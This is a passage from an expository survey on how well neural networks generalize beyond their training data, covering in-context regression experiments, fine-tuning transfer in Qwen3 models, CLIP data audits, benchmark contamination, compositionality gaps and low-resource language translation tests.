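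A model can approach this problem in two ways. Take a simple case with one input and no noise, where every training task had a slope of either 1 or 3 and the prompt contains points on a line of slope 2.4. A model that has memorized the training tasks will use the slope that fits best, 3, while one that has learned a general method for fitting lines will use 2.4.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizer. This changed between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below that threshold, more examples of the same tasks moved the models closer to memorization, while above it they moved the models closer to the general method and improved their predictions on new tasks.

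The memorizer's method has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a network that fitted its training data perfectly would have done badly on new tasks. These transformers succeeded because they fell slightly short of a perfect fit. In this setting, greater size alone does not make a network more general. Larger networks needed more training tasks to reach the threshold, presumably because they have more room to memorize. A standard penalty on large weights lowered the threshold.

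The new tasks in that study came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, set a harder test by leaving a whole region of tasks out of training. They treated each task's list of w values as a point on a sphere. Training tasks came only from within a certain angle of the north pole, so 90 degrees covers the northern hemisphere and 180 degrees covers the whole sphere. They tested the transformers on tasks from all over the sphere, including the area around the south pole.

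When the training angle was well below 120 degrees, the models did well only in or near the training region. From about 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, although tasks at the south pole were still 60 degrees from the nearest training task. This shift came at about 135 degrees when the outputs were noisy, and at about the same angle for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

This is a counterexample to the strict claim that networks generalize only within their training distribution, but the networks needed broad training coverage. The threshold angle of 120 degrees, out of a possible 180, covers 75 percent of the surface of an ordinary sphere and about 94 percent of the ten-dimensional sphere that Goddard and colleagues mainly used. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions and in higher ones, so the angular spread of the tasks seems to matter more than the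 share of the sphere they cover.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying the number of tasks and the angle. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the training region. Models trained on many tasks from a small region handled new tasks there but failed elsewhere. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide region did well on the whole sphere. Adding thousands of similar tasks may therefore improve a model on tasks of that kind without making it more general. When the prompt contained only a few examples, though, models trained on a narrow region beat the standard general method on tasks from that region, because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers.

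Even the widest range of tasks in this experiment contained only one type of rule, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Goddard and colleagues point to earlier studies in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution than in training, or when the type of rule changed. In the studies that changed the type of rule, the models largely failed even after training on a variety of tasks. Goddard and colleagues suspect that more varied training inputs would have helped the models handle a different input distribution, and they found some noisy evidence for this.

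*-CFQ* (2020) tested models on translating questions into database queries and found that more training data kept improving performance on new combinations, but that these remained hard at every training size. Redhardt, Akram and Schug argued in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that scale can produce the ability to handle new combinations. Pruthi and colleagues group that paper with work in which models succeed only if training covers the parts in each position and includes sufficiently varied combinations. More data will help most if they add the positions or combinations that were missing.

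### Facts that a model has read but never used

Internet text states far more facts than it uses in worked-out reasoning. For example, an encyclopedia may mention a rare grain once, and no one may ever have written out any reasoning that involves it. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can still reason with such facts.

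In one experiment, the researchers invented 32 people and 32 relations, such as "assessor" and "trainer", which gave 1,024 facts. The training data stated every fact on its own and also included worked examples that followed several relations in a row, such as from a person to their assessor and then to the assessor's trainer. The researchers kept some facts out of all the worked examples, then asked questions that required at least one of those facts. A wrong answer could reflect a reasoning gap, because the model had been trained on the fact but not on any example that used it.

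In every reported setting, a mixture of single facts and worked examples beat either alone on these questions. Practice in combining some facts thus helped the model use others. But the transfer was incomplete, since the best accuracy fell as the researchers left more facts out of the worked examples.

Huang and colleagues also derived the best mixture for a simplified transformer. If z is the length of the reasoning chain multiplied by the share of facts that the worked examples use, the best weight for single facts is approximately

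1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

With chains of two steps and half of the facts in worked examples, z is 1 and the best weight on plain facts is 0.5. With chains of four steps, z is 2 and the best weight rises to about 0.58. Huang and colleagues explain that longer examples use up more of a fixed training budget, so it becomes more important to reserve part of it for plain facts.

They then pretrained a language model with 150 million weights on different proportions of mathematical web pages and worked solutions to mathematical problems, always using 10 billion tokens in total. They measured how well the model predicted the solutions to school mathematics problems. With web pages alone, its average error was 1.785. With 20 percent worked solutions, the error fell to 1.608, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 17 to 20 percent. With worked solutions alone,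 the error was 7.513 and the typical probability was only about 0.05 percent.

The last result reflects repetition as well as a narrow source. The collection of worked solutions was so small that training went through it about 36 times, and the model's predictions on the test problems got steadily worse as it fitted the training text more closely. This experiment is better evidence about pretraining than most because it changes the pretraining data directly, but the model was small and the researchers measured prediction error instead of correct answers.

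### The same lessons for strong and weak models

The DataAlchemy experiments suggested that narrow fine-tuning teaches a narrow skill, even to a model with broad pretraining. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that the outcome can depend on the model. They fine-tuned four pretrained Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same 20,480 mathematics problems and solutions, each solution with a long chain of thought.

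The largest model improved at mathematics, and also at programming and science, which the fine-tuning had not covered. The middle two improved less. The smallest gained little or got worse, even at mathematics. It learned to write long answers and kept writing them, while the larger models' answers became shorter as their accuracy rose. Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to imitate the look of reasoning, while stronger ones learn procedures such as checking a result or going back after a mistake.

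They also fine-tuned models only on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 3, 5, 7 and 10 to make 24: (10 − 7) × (5 + 3). The solutions contained a lot of trial and error but only simple arithmetic. The table gives scores in percent before and after this training.

| Test | Qwen3, 14 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | InternLM2.5, 20 billion weights |
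|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 → 91.5 | 76.8 → 87.6 | 53.7 → 54.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7 → 41.7 | 12.0 → 26.0 | 1.7 → 2.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 → 43.8 | 29.1 → 32.8 | 17.6 → 22.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1 → 53.0 | 39.7 → 41.6 | 20.9 → 25.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 → 65.4 | 55.2 → 56.6 | 34.3 → 47.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 → 61.3 | 54.8 → 52.3 | 51.1 → 39.6 |

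The 14-billion-weight model went from 14.7 to 41.7 percent on competition problems after training on a number game. The game cannot have taught it the algebra and geometry those problems need, so it must have had most of that knowledge already. The game probably taught it to search and check more thoroughly. This would also explain why the result differs from DataAlchemy's. A pretrained model can apply a habit such as trying another approach to many problems it has knowledge about, whereas a rule about two arbitrary labels applies to nothing else.

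The comparison between the Qwen3 models does not isolate the effect of pretraining, since the stronger models were also larger. InternLM2.5 provides a partial check on the effect of size. It was the largest of the three models in the table, but it started with the lowest scores and gained almost nothing in mathematics, so size alone does not explain which models benefit. Ren and colleagues note that a model's capability also reflects its pretraining data and the specialized data that developers often add towards the end of pretraining. They did not vary those data, so their results cannot show which data mattered.

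The length of training also affected the results. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the 14-billion-weight model had improved at mathematics but little elsewhere, and it had got worse on some tests. Over eight passes, its scores on many tests fell at first, then rose above where they started. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the training did not generalize.

For a fixed amount of training, repeating fewer examples sometimes worked better than using more varied ones. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 problems with one pass through 20,000, keeping the number and size of training steps the same. The smaller, repeated set gave better results on most tests, including the competition problems, where it scored 61.7 percent against 48.0 percent for the larger set. Eight passes through all 20,000 problems raised that score to 66.0 percent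 but took far more computation. Long solutions seem to be hard to learn from in one pass, so a model may need some repetition before it can benefit from more variety.

### A puzzle solver that cannot recognize a solved puzzle

Even a million different examples can lack the variety that matters. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small transformer from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training example listed a random starting position and then every move a conventional solving program made to solve it.

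The model then solved 99.9 percent of new random puzzles. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it made exactly the same moves the solving program would have. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, so the model could not have memorized the answers. This is impressive generalization by the standards of the experiments with letters.

But when Bhatia gave the model a puzzle that needed only one move, it made several wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same with a puzzle that was already solved. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

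Random puzzles are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random starting positions would most likely include none. Every training solution passes through a position one move from the end, so the model had completed that last move a million times, but always after many earlier moves. A program that worked out the current position and chose a move from it would have had no trouble starting near the solution. The model must have relied partly on something else, perhaps on how far through a solution it was, and nothing in its training data penalized this.

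The starting positions varied in how the tiles were arranged, but almost all were a similar distance from the solution, and the model failed when that distance changed. Similarly, giving the regression models more tasks from one narrow region did not prepare them for the other side of the sphere. In both cases, the training data had to vary in whatever respect the new situation differed. Only about one in three million random puzzles starts within 20 moves of the solution, so a thousand puzzles scrambled with just a few moves would supply more easy starting positions than a billion random ones. The quick repair in DataAlchemy suggests that a small number might be enough.

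## Audits of training data: was the "unseen" test really unseen?

When a model is trained on web data rather than purpose-made examples, researchers need to audit that data by searching it for anything that makes a test less new than it looks.

An auditor can search the training data for the test items themselves, for the concepts in them, or for material in the same style. The simplest next step is to check whether the model does better on items with more matches. This takes little computing, but a higher score on those items may not be due to the matches, because common things may also be easier. The web has many pictures of dogs, for example, and dogs are easier to recognize than species of flatworm. A stricter method is to delete the matches, train a new model on the rest and measure how far its score falls. That can take days of computing even for a small model, and it tests only the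 kind of match the auditor chose to delete.

Many of the most thorough audits concern CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP trains on pictures with captions and learns to give each picture and its caption similar representations. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for every possible answer ("a photo of a goldfish"), and CLIP picks the one whose representation is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the test. OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, but other groups have trained versions of CLIP on public collections such as LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

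### How often a concept appeared

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests occurred in five public collections of captioned pictures. Most of the concepts were objects, such as a goldfish, and some were scenes or activities. A picture counted only if its caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program also detected it. The paper then compared these counts with the results of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

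Accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time the number of pictures was multiplied by ten:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pictures)

Suppose a and b are both 10 percentage points. Accuracy is then 30 percent for a concept with 100 pictures, 40 percent for one with 1,000 and 50 percent for one with 10,000. Going from 30 to 40 percent takes 900 more pictures, and going from 40 to 50 percent takes 9,000 more. Reaching 80 percent would take 10 million pictures in total.

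The paper's appendix gives average accuracy for concepts in each range of frequency, including those for which the search found no pictures at all. These are the results, in percent, for one design of CLIP trained on four collections:

| Training collection | 0 pictures found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pictures) | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
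| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

The scores in the zero column are mostly the lowest in their rows, but they are well above chance. Most of these tests have between 100 and 1,000 answer choices, so guessing would be right 1 percent of the time or less. A larger model trained on LAION-400M reached 60.4 percent on concepts with no matches.

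A count of zero does not prove that a concept was absent from the training data. Udandarao and colleagues set the tagging program to avoid false matches, which made it miss some real ones, and they left the zero counts out of their main analysis because they are unreliable. Models trained on LAION-400M did about as well on concepts with no matches as on those with one to ten, which suggests that many of the concepts with no matches were in the data. CLIP could also have recognized some things it had never seen, as someone who knows what a grebe is could probably pick out a red-necked grebe from its name.

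The table also shows a difference in accuracy that frequency does not explain. For concepts with one to ten matching pictures, accuracy was 12 percent after training on 3 million pictures and 52 percent after training on 400 million. The comparison is rough, because the concepts in each range differ between collections and the search may miss more matches in some collections than in others. Still, the difference is what we would expect if a broad collection teaches a model things that also help it with rare concepts.

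Frequency seems to be a cause of accuracy, not just a sign that a concept is easy. Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained without the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests. Its accuracy was substantially lower, but it still rose with frequency. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) tested this more directly by showing a model rare concepts more often during training. That model beat a standard one on rare concepts after seeing only half as many pictures in total. Some common concepts still had low accuracy, so frequency is not the only factor.

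Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 68.3 percent on ImageNet but 37.9 percent on the rare concepts. The best model they tested scored 83.4 and 71.9 percent, a much smaller gap. Part of the gap may not be due to rarity, since many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft models that look very similar.

In text, too, most of the knowledge in language models' training data appears there only rarely, according to Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small language models on words that had occurred fewer than eight times in training. Adding one training sentence that contained the word to the prompt raised the accuracy of almost all the models, as we would expect if they had seen too few examples of the word. For more common words, adding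 such a sentence usually made results worse.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for test pictures whose objects each appeared somewhere in CLIP's training data, but never all together. CLIP then had to find the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture. With these new combinations, it found pictures about as well as it did with familiar ones, and was only slightly worse at finding captions.

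The frequency of the individual objects in the training data predicted success. The researchers took the geometric mean of these frequencies, so a picture with one object seen 10,000 times and another seen 100 times gets a combined frequency of √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. One rare object lowers the predicted success a lot. The link between object frequency and success fits the idea that models learn reusable parts.

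But some of the "new" combinations may not have been new, because the search counted an object only if the caption mentioned it, and captions often leave out background objects. A model may also find the right picture by recognizing just one of the objects.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that pairings matter as well. They measured how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

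pointwise mutual information = log(P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)))

If "dog" and "sofa" each occur in 1 percent of captions, they would appear together in 0.01 percent by chance. If they appear together in 0.1 percent, the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 10. Accuracy tended to be higher for pairs with higher ratios, including in larger models that use CLIP to process pictures. The correlations were 0.70 and 0.62 on two tests in which those models answered questions about pictures. CLIP can thus handle many new combinations, but it still does better when the objects usually go together.

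### Two studies of sketches that seem to disagree

ImageNet has companion tests that show the same kinds of object in other styles. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Networks trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on both, while CLIP does well. CLIP might generalize better, or its training data might simply have included many drawings.

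In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues first searched the training data, LAION-400M, for near-duplicates of the test sketches and found them for 3.1 percent. CLIP recognized about 35 percent of the sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69 percent of those with a near-duplicate.

The researchers then added ImageNet's photographs to a version of LAION with about 200 million pictures. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every picture that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was, 8.3 million in all. The closest match to each sketch in CLIP's training data was then no closer than the one a network trained on ImageNet alone would have seen. A CLIP model newly trained on the remaining pictures scored 44.8 percent on the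 sketches, down from 50.2. An ImageNet-trained network that did equally well on photographs would be expected to score about 14 percent. On ImageNet-R, a similar deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 percent.

A year later, several of the same researchers seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on 13,000 hand-labelled pictures to tell photographs from renditions, such as sketches and paintings. The researchers used it to select 57 million photographs from LAION, then trained CLIP on only those. This model scored 17.8 percent on tests made of renditions, while a model trained on a random sample of 57 million LAION pictures, which included renditions, scored 39.6 percent. The photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs, at 39.7 percent against 37.0, so its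 training had not been poor in general. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, its accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at about 40 percent of the other model's.

The 2023 study addressed sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or close relatives of the test items. The 2024 study addressed domain contamination, where the training data contain other items in the same style. If a test included a sketch of a dog, the 2023 study removed sketches that closely resembled it but kept sketches of other animals. The 2024 team ran its classifier on the 2023 training data and found that at least 6.4 percent of the pictures, more than 11 million, were renditions.

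Both results can therefore be right. After the first deletion, CLIP still knew dogs from photographs and sketches from drawings of other things, so a sketch of a dog was largely a new combination of familiar parts. In the second study one of the parts, the style, was almost entirely missing. (The classifier was right about 98 percent of the time when it called a picture a photograph, so as many as a million of the 57 million may have been something else.)

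Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this explanation in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) by choosing which styles and objects to include in CLIP's training data. The table gives accuracy on sketches of one fixed group of objects.

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches (percent) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
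| The same, plus sketches of objects that were wrong answers in the test | 28.1 |
| The same, but with sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9 |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches that included the tested objects | 44.3 |

Adding clip art, paintings and other styles to the training data raised accuracy by more than 10 points, even without any pictures from the sketch collection, though these styles included quick doodles, which are similar to sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated objects raised accuracy further, as expected if CLIP could combine a known style with a known object. But adding sketches of objects that were wrong answers on the test lowered it slightly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut, assuming that any sketch shows one of the objects that appeared as sketches in training. Even the best mixture without sketches of the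 tested objects fell 7 points short of the result with them. Models that had never trained on the doodles failed to recognize them, however many other styles they had seen.

CLIP is an old model, and most current systems train on far more data. These audits are still useful because researchers were able to retrain CLIP without part of its training data, which is usually too expensive to do with a large language model.

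### Documents that teach a method

For language models, a cheaper approach is to estimate which training documents affected a particular answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The researchers then scored 5 million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer:

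influence of document x = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how the model's error on the document changes as the model's weights change, and ∇f does the same for the log-probability of the answer. H describes how the slope of the overall training error changes as the weights change. The formula estimates, without retraining the model, how the answer's log-probability would change if the document counted for more in training. A score of 1 means the answer would become about 2.7 times as likely.

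The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger one's. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. The influential documents for these questions often showed how to do the calculation. For example, for all 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line through two points, the larger model's top 100 included documents that gave the method, as a formula or as computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers.

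This suggests that the models had learned a method they could apply to new numbers. However, the 2.5 billion tokens were only a sample of the pretraining data, and the answers may have been in the rest. For slopes and equations, the researchers found hardly any answers in the sample, so the fact that none were influential is weak evidence. The evidence from arithmetic is stronger because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 questions, and the documents with those answers were not among the most influential. The study also looked only at pretraining, although the models that gave the answers had been fine-tuned.

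The results of Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model can solve problems missing from its pretraining data, as long as the data contain the method. But school arithmetic and slope calculations appear in many documents, so the results do not show how a model would do with a method that its data never described.

### Test questions in other words

Developers usually check for contamination by searching for strings of words that appear in both the training data and the test. *SRPO* (2026), for example, looked for eight-token sequences shared by its training data and seven benchmarks. It found three, all common phrases such as "find the value of x such that", and described one benchmark as free of contamination. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched for 13-word sequences from 303,139 test items and removed the overlaps from both the tests and the training data. Neither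 search would find a test question that had been reworded in the training data.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For instance, one programming test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained one that does this with different names and a different method.

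The researchers searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data. A program found the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. By this measure, at least 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces (competition programming) and all of those in MBPP (basic Python programming) had a duplicate. The most effective standard filter would have removed only 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and almost none of the MBPP ones. The audit also found exact copies of about half the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since removed those copies.

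A test problem counted as duplicated if the judge matched it to even one of 100 candidates, so the judge's mistakes matter. On pairs that people had labelled, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. At that rate, if the errors were independent, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match more than 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.945^100). A stronger model rechecked the matches, and the CodeForces figure depends heavily on its accuracy. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40 percent of the closest candidates were duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because the search missed some real duplicates and covered little of the pretraining data.

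To see whether duplicates raise scores, they fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples that included reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Each of these problems had four reworded versions, to match the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. They then tested the models on the other half, for which there were no duplicates. Compared with models fine-tuned without any, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher, Qwen3 9.9 and Qwen3.5 11.4. (Part of Olmo's advantage arose because the comparison model got worse during training.)

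Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that a model gets better at new items from the same benchmark but not at related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't carry over to related benchmarks is mixed. The related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored close to chance with or without the duplicates, and the one for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions rather than logic puzzles. The most closely matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which are both programming tests, and training on reworded MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0 percent.

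Reworded test questions in the training data can make a benchmark score a poor guide to how a model handles unfamiliar problems. But a model that improves on problems with no duplicate in that data has done more than memorize answers. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can be useful in practice, and that developers may deliberately try to include every common task in the training data.

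### When the data are private

This audit was possible only because Olmo's developers publish their data. Spiesberger and colleagues expect private collections to contain more duplicates, partly because they are larger and partly because many developers now reword existing text to produce more training data. Without access to a collection, outsiders cannot count concepts, search for reworded questions, check how many sketches it contains, or remove some of the data and retrain the model.

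Outsiders can look for indirect signs that a model trained on a test. If it never trained on the test file, it should assign the published order of the questions no higher probability than a shuffled order. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) ran this check on four models, including Qwen2.5-VL, and three medical benchmarks. Two of the twelve model-benchmark pairs looked suspicious, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. The paper also found that pictures in one benchmark closely resembled pictures in public collections taken from medical papers. It interpreted this as a sign of a shared source, because the pictures were not exact copies.

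Detection methods cannot settle whether a model has already seen a test's questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied two such methods to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Most of the model families showed signs of having trained on at least some benchmarks, while Google's Gemma 3 showed less evidence of this, especially on a set of school mathematics problems. The paper calls these signs suggestive, since nobody outside the companies can check them against the real training data. A model that shows no signs may still have trained on reworded questions or on thousands of problems of the same type.

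Developers can check their own data and publish the rule they used. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) calls a test unseen only if no training data came from the same dataset or source collection and fewer than 0.5 percent of the test items overlap with a training text. The source rule catches some similar material that a search for shared words would miss, but a reworded question from another source would still pass both checks.

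Test designers can also keep their questions secret, as some do with games used to test AI systems. This keeps copies out of the training data if the questions do not leak. It does not rule out domain contamination, because a secret question may still use familiar concepts in a familiar format.

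## Tests that supply missing knowledge or change familiar rules

Experimenters without access to a model's training data can still supply a missing fact or rule in the prompt, which helps show whether the model failed because its training didn't cover that information or because it couldn't reason with it. They can also change a familiar rule, such as the base used in arithmetic, and check whether the model can follow the new one.

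### Dividing a failure into its causes

Suppose a model has to score hands in an obscure card game. It gets 40 percent of hands right without the rules in its prompt and 85 percent right with them. Scoring takes three steps: sorting the cards into sets, valuing each set and subtracting penalties. When experimenters test each step separately, giving the model the rules and the correct results of any earlier steps, it gets each step right 95 percent of the time.

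If errors in different steps are independent, the model should get all three steps right for 0.95³ of hands, or 85.7 percent. The 60 points between its unaided score and a perfect one then have three sources:

| Source of failure | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge of the rules | 85 − 40 | 45 |
| Errors within single steps | 100 − 85.7 | 14.3 |
| Failure to combine the steps | 85.7 − 85 | 0.7 |

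Most of this failure is a coverage gap. The errors within steps could be a reasoning gap or a reliability gap. Running the same hands several times would help distinguish the two, because a model that misapplies a rule will tend to repeat its mistakes.

The least secure assumption is that the errors are independent. The same single-step scores could come from errors on different hands or on the same ones. If the model's errors in the three steps all fall on different hands, it should get 85 percent of hands right (100 − 3 × 5), and failure to combine the steps accounts for none of its errors. If they all fall on the same difficult hands, it should get 95 percent right, and failure to combine the steps accounts for 10 points.

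The calculation also assumes that the rules in the prompt are complete, that the model interprets them correctly, and that they add only knowledge. A worked example would also demonstrate the procedure, so part of the improvement would come from easier reasoning. The model may also reach its score some other way, without taking these three steps.

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure that does not require independent errors. They asked models from the GPT-3 family questions that each needed two facts, and found that the models often knew both facts but got the question wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models and more kinds of task. The measure is

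compositionality gap = (cases with both steps right but the whole wrong) / (cases with both steps right)

In one task, a model must give the birth year of a song's artist. For "Heartbreak Hotel", it must identify Elvis Presley and then his birth year, 1935. If a model gets both steps right when asked separately for 200 songs, but gives the right year from the song alone for only 120 of them, the gap is 40 percent.

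In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72 percent in the smallest model to 39 percent in the largest, but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion weights. The models had to answer at once, without writing down the artist first. Reasoning models, which can write intermediate steps, had smaller gaps. The gap was 49 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18 percent for its reasoning model, o4-mini. Among DeepSeek's models, it was 41 percent without reasoning and 31 percent with it. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from having to do both steps without writing anything down.

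Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate answer inside a small Llama model. When the model was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, they could usually detect the English opposite partway through the computation. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, even when the year was right. The model seemed to go straight from film to year. A correct answer to a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that a model combined two facts. Similarly, equivalent chains of functions let small models succeed without recombining anything.

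*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a more severe gap in an experiment with facts about 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group, the model failed when asked for the birthday of a person's friend. More facts about either person would not have helped, because the model could already name the friend and give the birthday when asked about the friend by name.

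### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no presence on the web, but linguists have described it in a 500-page grammar. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used the grammar to create a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The model receives the grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences with English translations, and has to translate new sentences. Because pretraining includes almost no Kalamang, the test measures how much of the missing knowledge a prompt can supply.

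The usual score, ChrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports the original study's score for translating English into Kalamang as 45.8. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole grammar at once, later scored 59.1, higher than a person who had learned from the same materials.

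*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) pointed out weaknesses in this comparison. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. In the Gemini study, the person also rated both the model's translations and their own.

Aycock and colleagues then asked which part of the book was useful. They separated its translated examples from its grammar explanations and gave each to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the results with ChrF++, a version of the measure that also accounts for word order.

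| Material in the prompt | Length (thousands of tokens) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 22.7 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The book tripled the score for translation into Kalamang, but nearly all of the gain came from its examples. The model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the plain examples, but only 0.7 higher than with examples that included word-by-word analysis. When translating into English, it scored slightly lower with the book than with the plain examples. A person who reads that the verb comes last can apply this rule to every sentence, but the model apparently got little from such rules once it had examples to imitate. This is a reasoning gap by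 the definitions used here, since the model had the rules but did not apply them.

The book may partly explain the poor results, because its author wrote it for linguists rather than learners. When Aycock and colleagues instead supplied a list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order, Gemini scored up to 8 points higher at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones than it did with the whole book. It could therefore use grammatical knowledge in some forms and for some tasks.

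These scores come from models from 2023 and 2024. Newer work examines how well models use reference material. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) replaces real languages with formal grammars that generate matching strings in two artificial languages, which rules out earlier exposure. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) rewards models for making better use of dictionaries, grammars and similar material. If models use explanations poorly because they lack practice, this training should help without adding any text in the new language to pretraining.

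### Programming languages that almost nobody uses

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models to solve them in rare languages deliberately designed to be awkward. A computer can check whether the solutions are right. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Programs in Shakespeare look like dialogue from a play. GitHub listed 684,596 public projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, so these languages are rare in training data but probably not absent.

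The prompt contained full documentation for the language, and a program counted only if it passed all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python. In the rare languages, none solved more than 6.2 percent on a first attempt, and every problem they solved was from the easiest of four levels. Three worked examples barely helped. Several rounds of error messages raised the best score to 11.2 percent. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the main obstacle was unfamiliarity with the languages.

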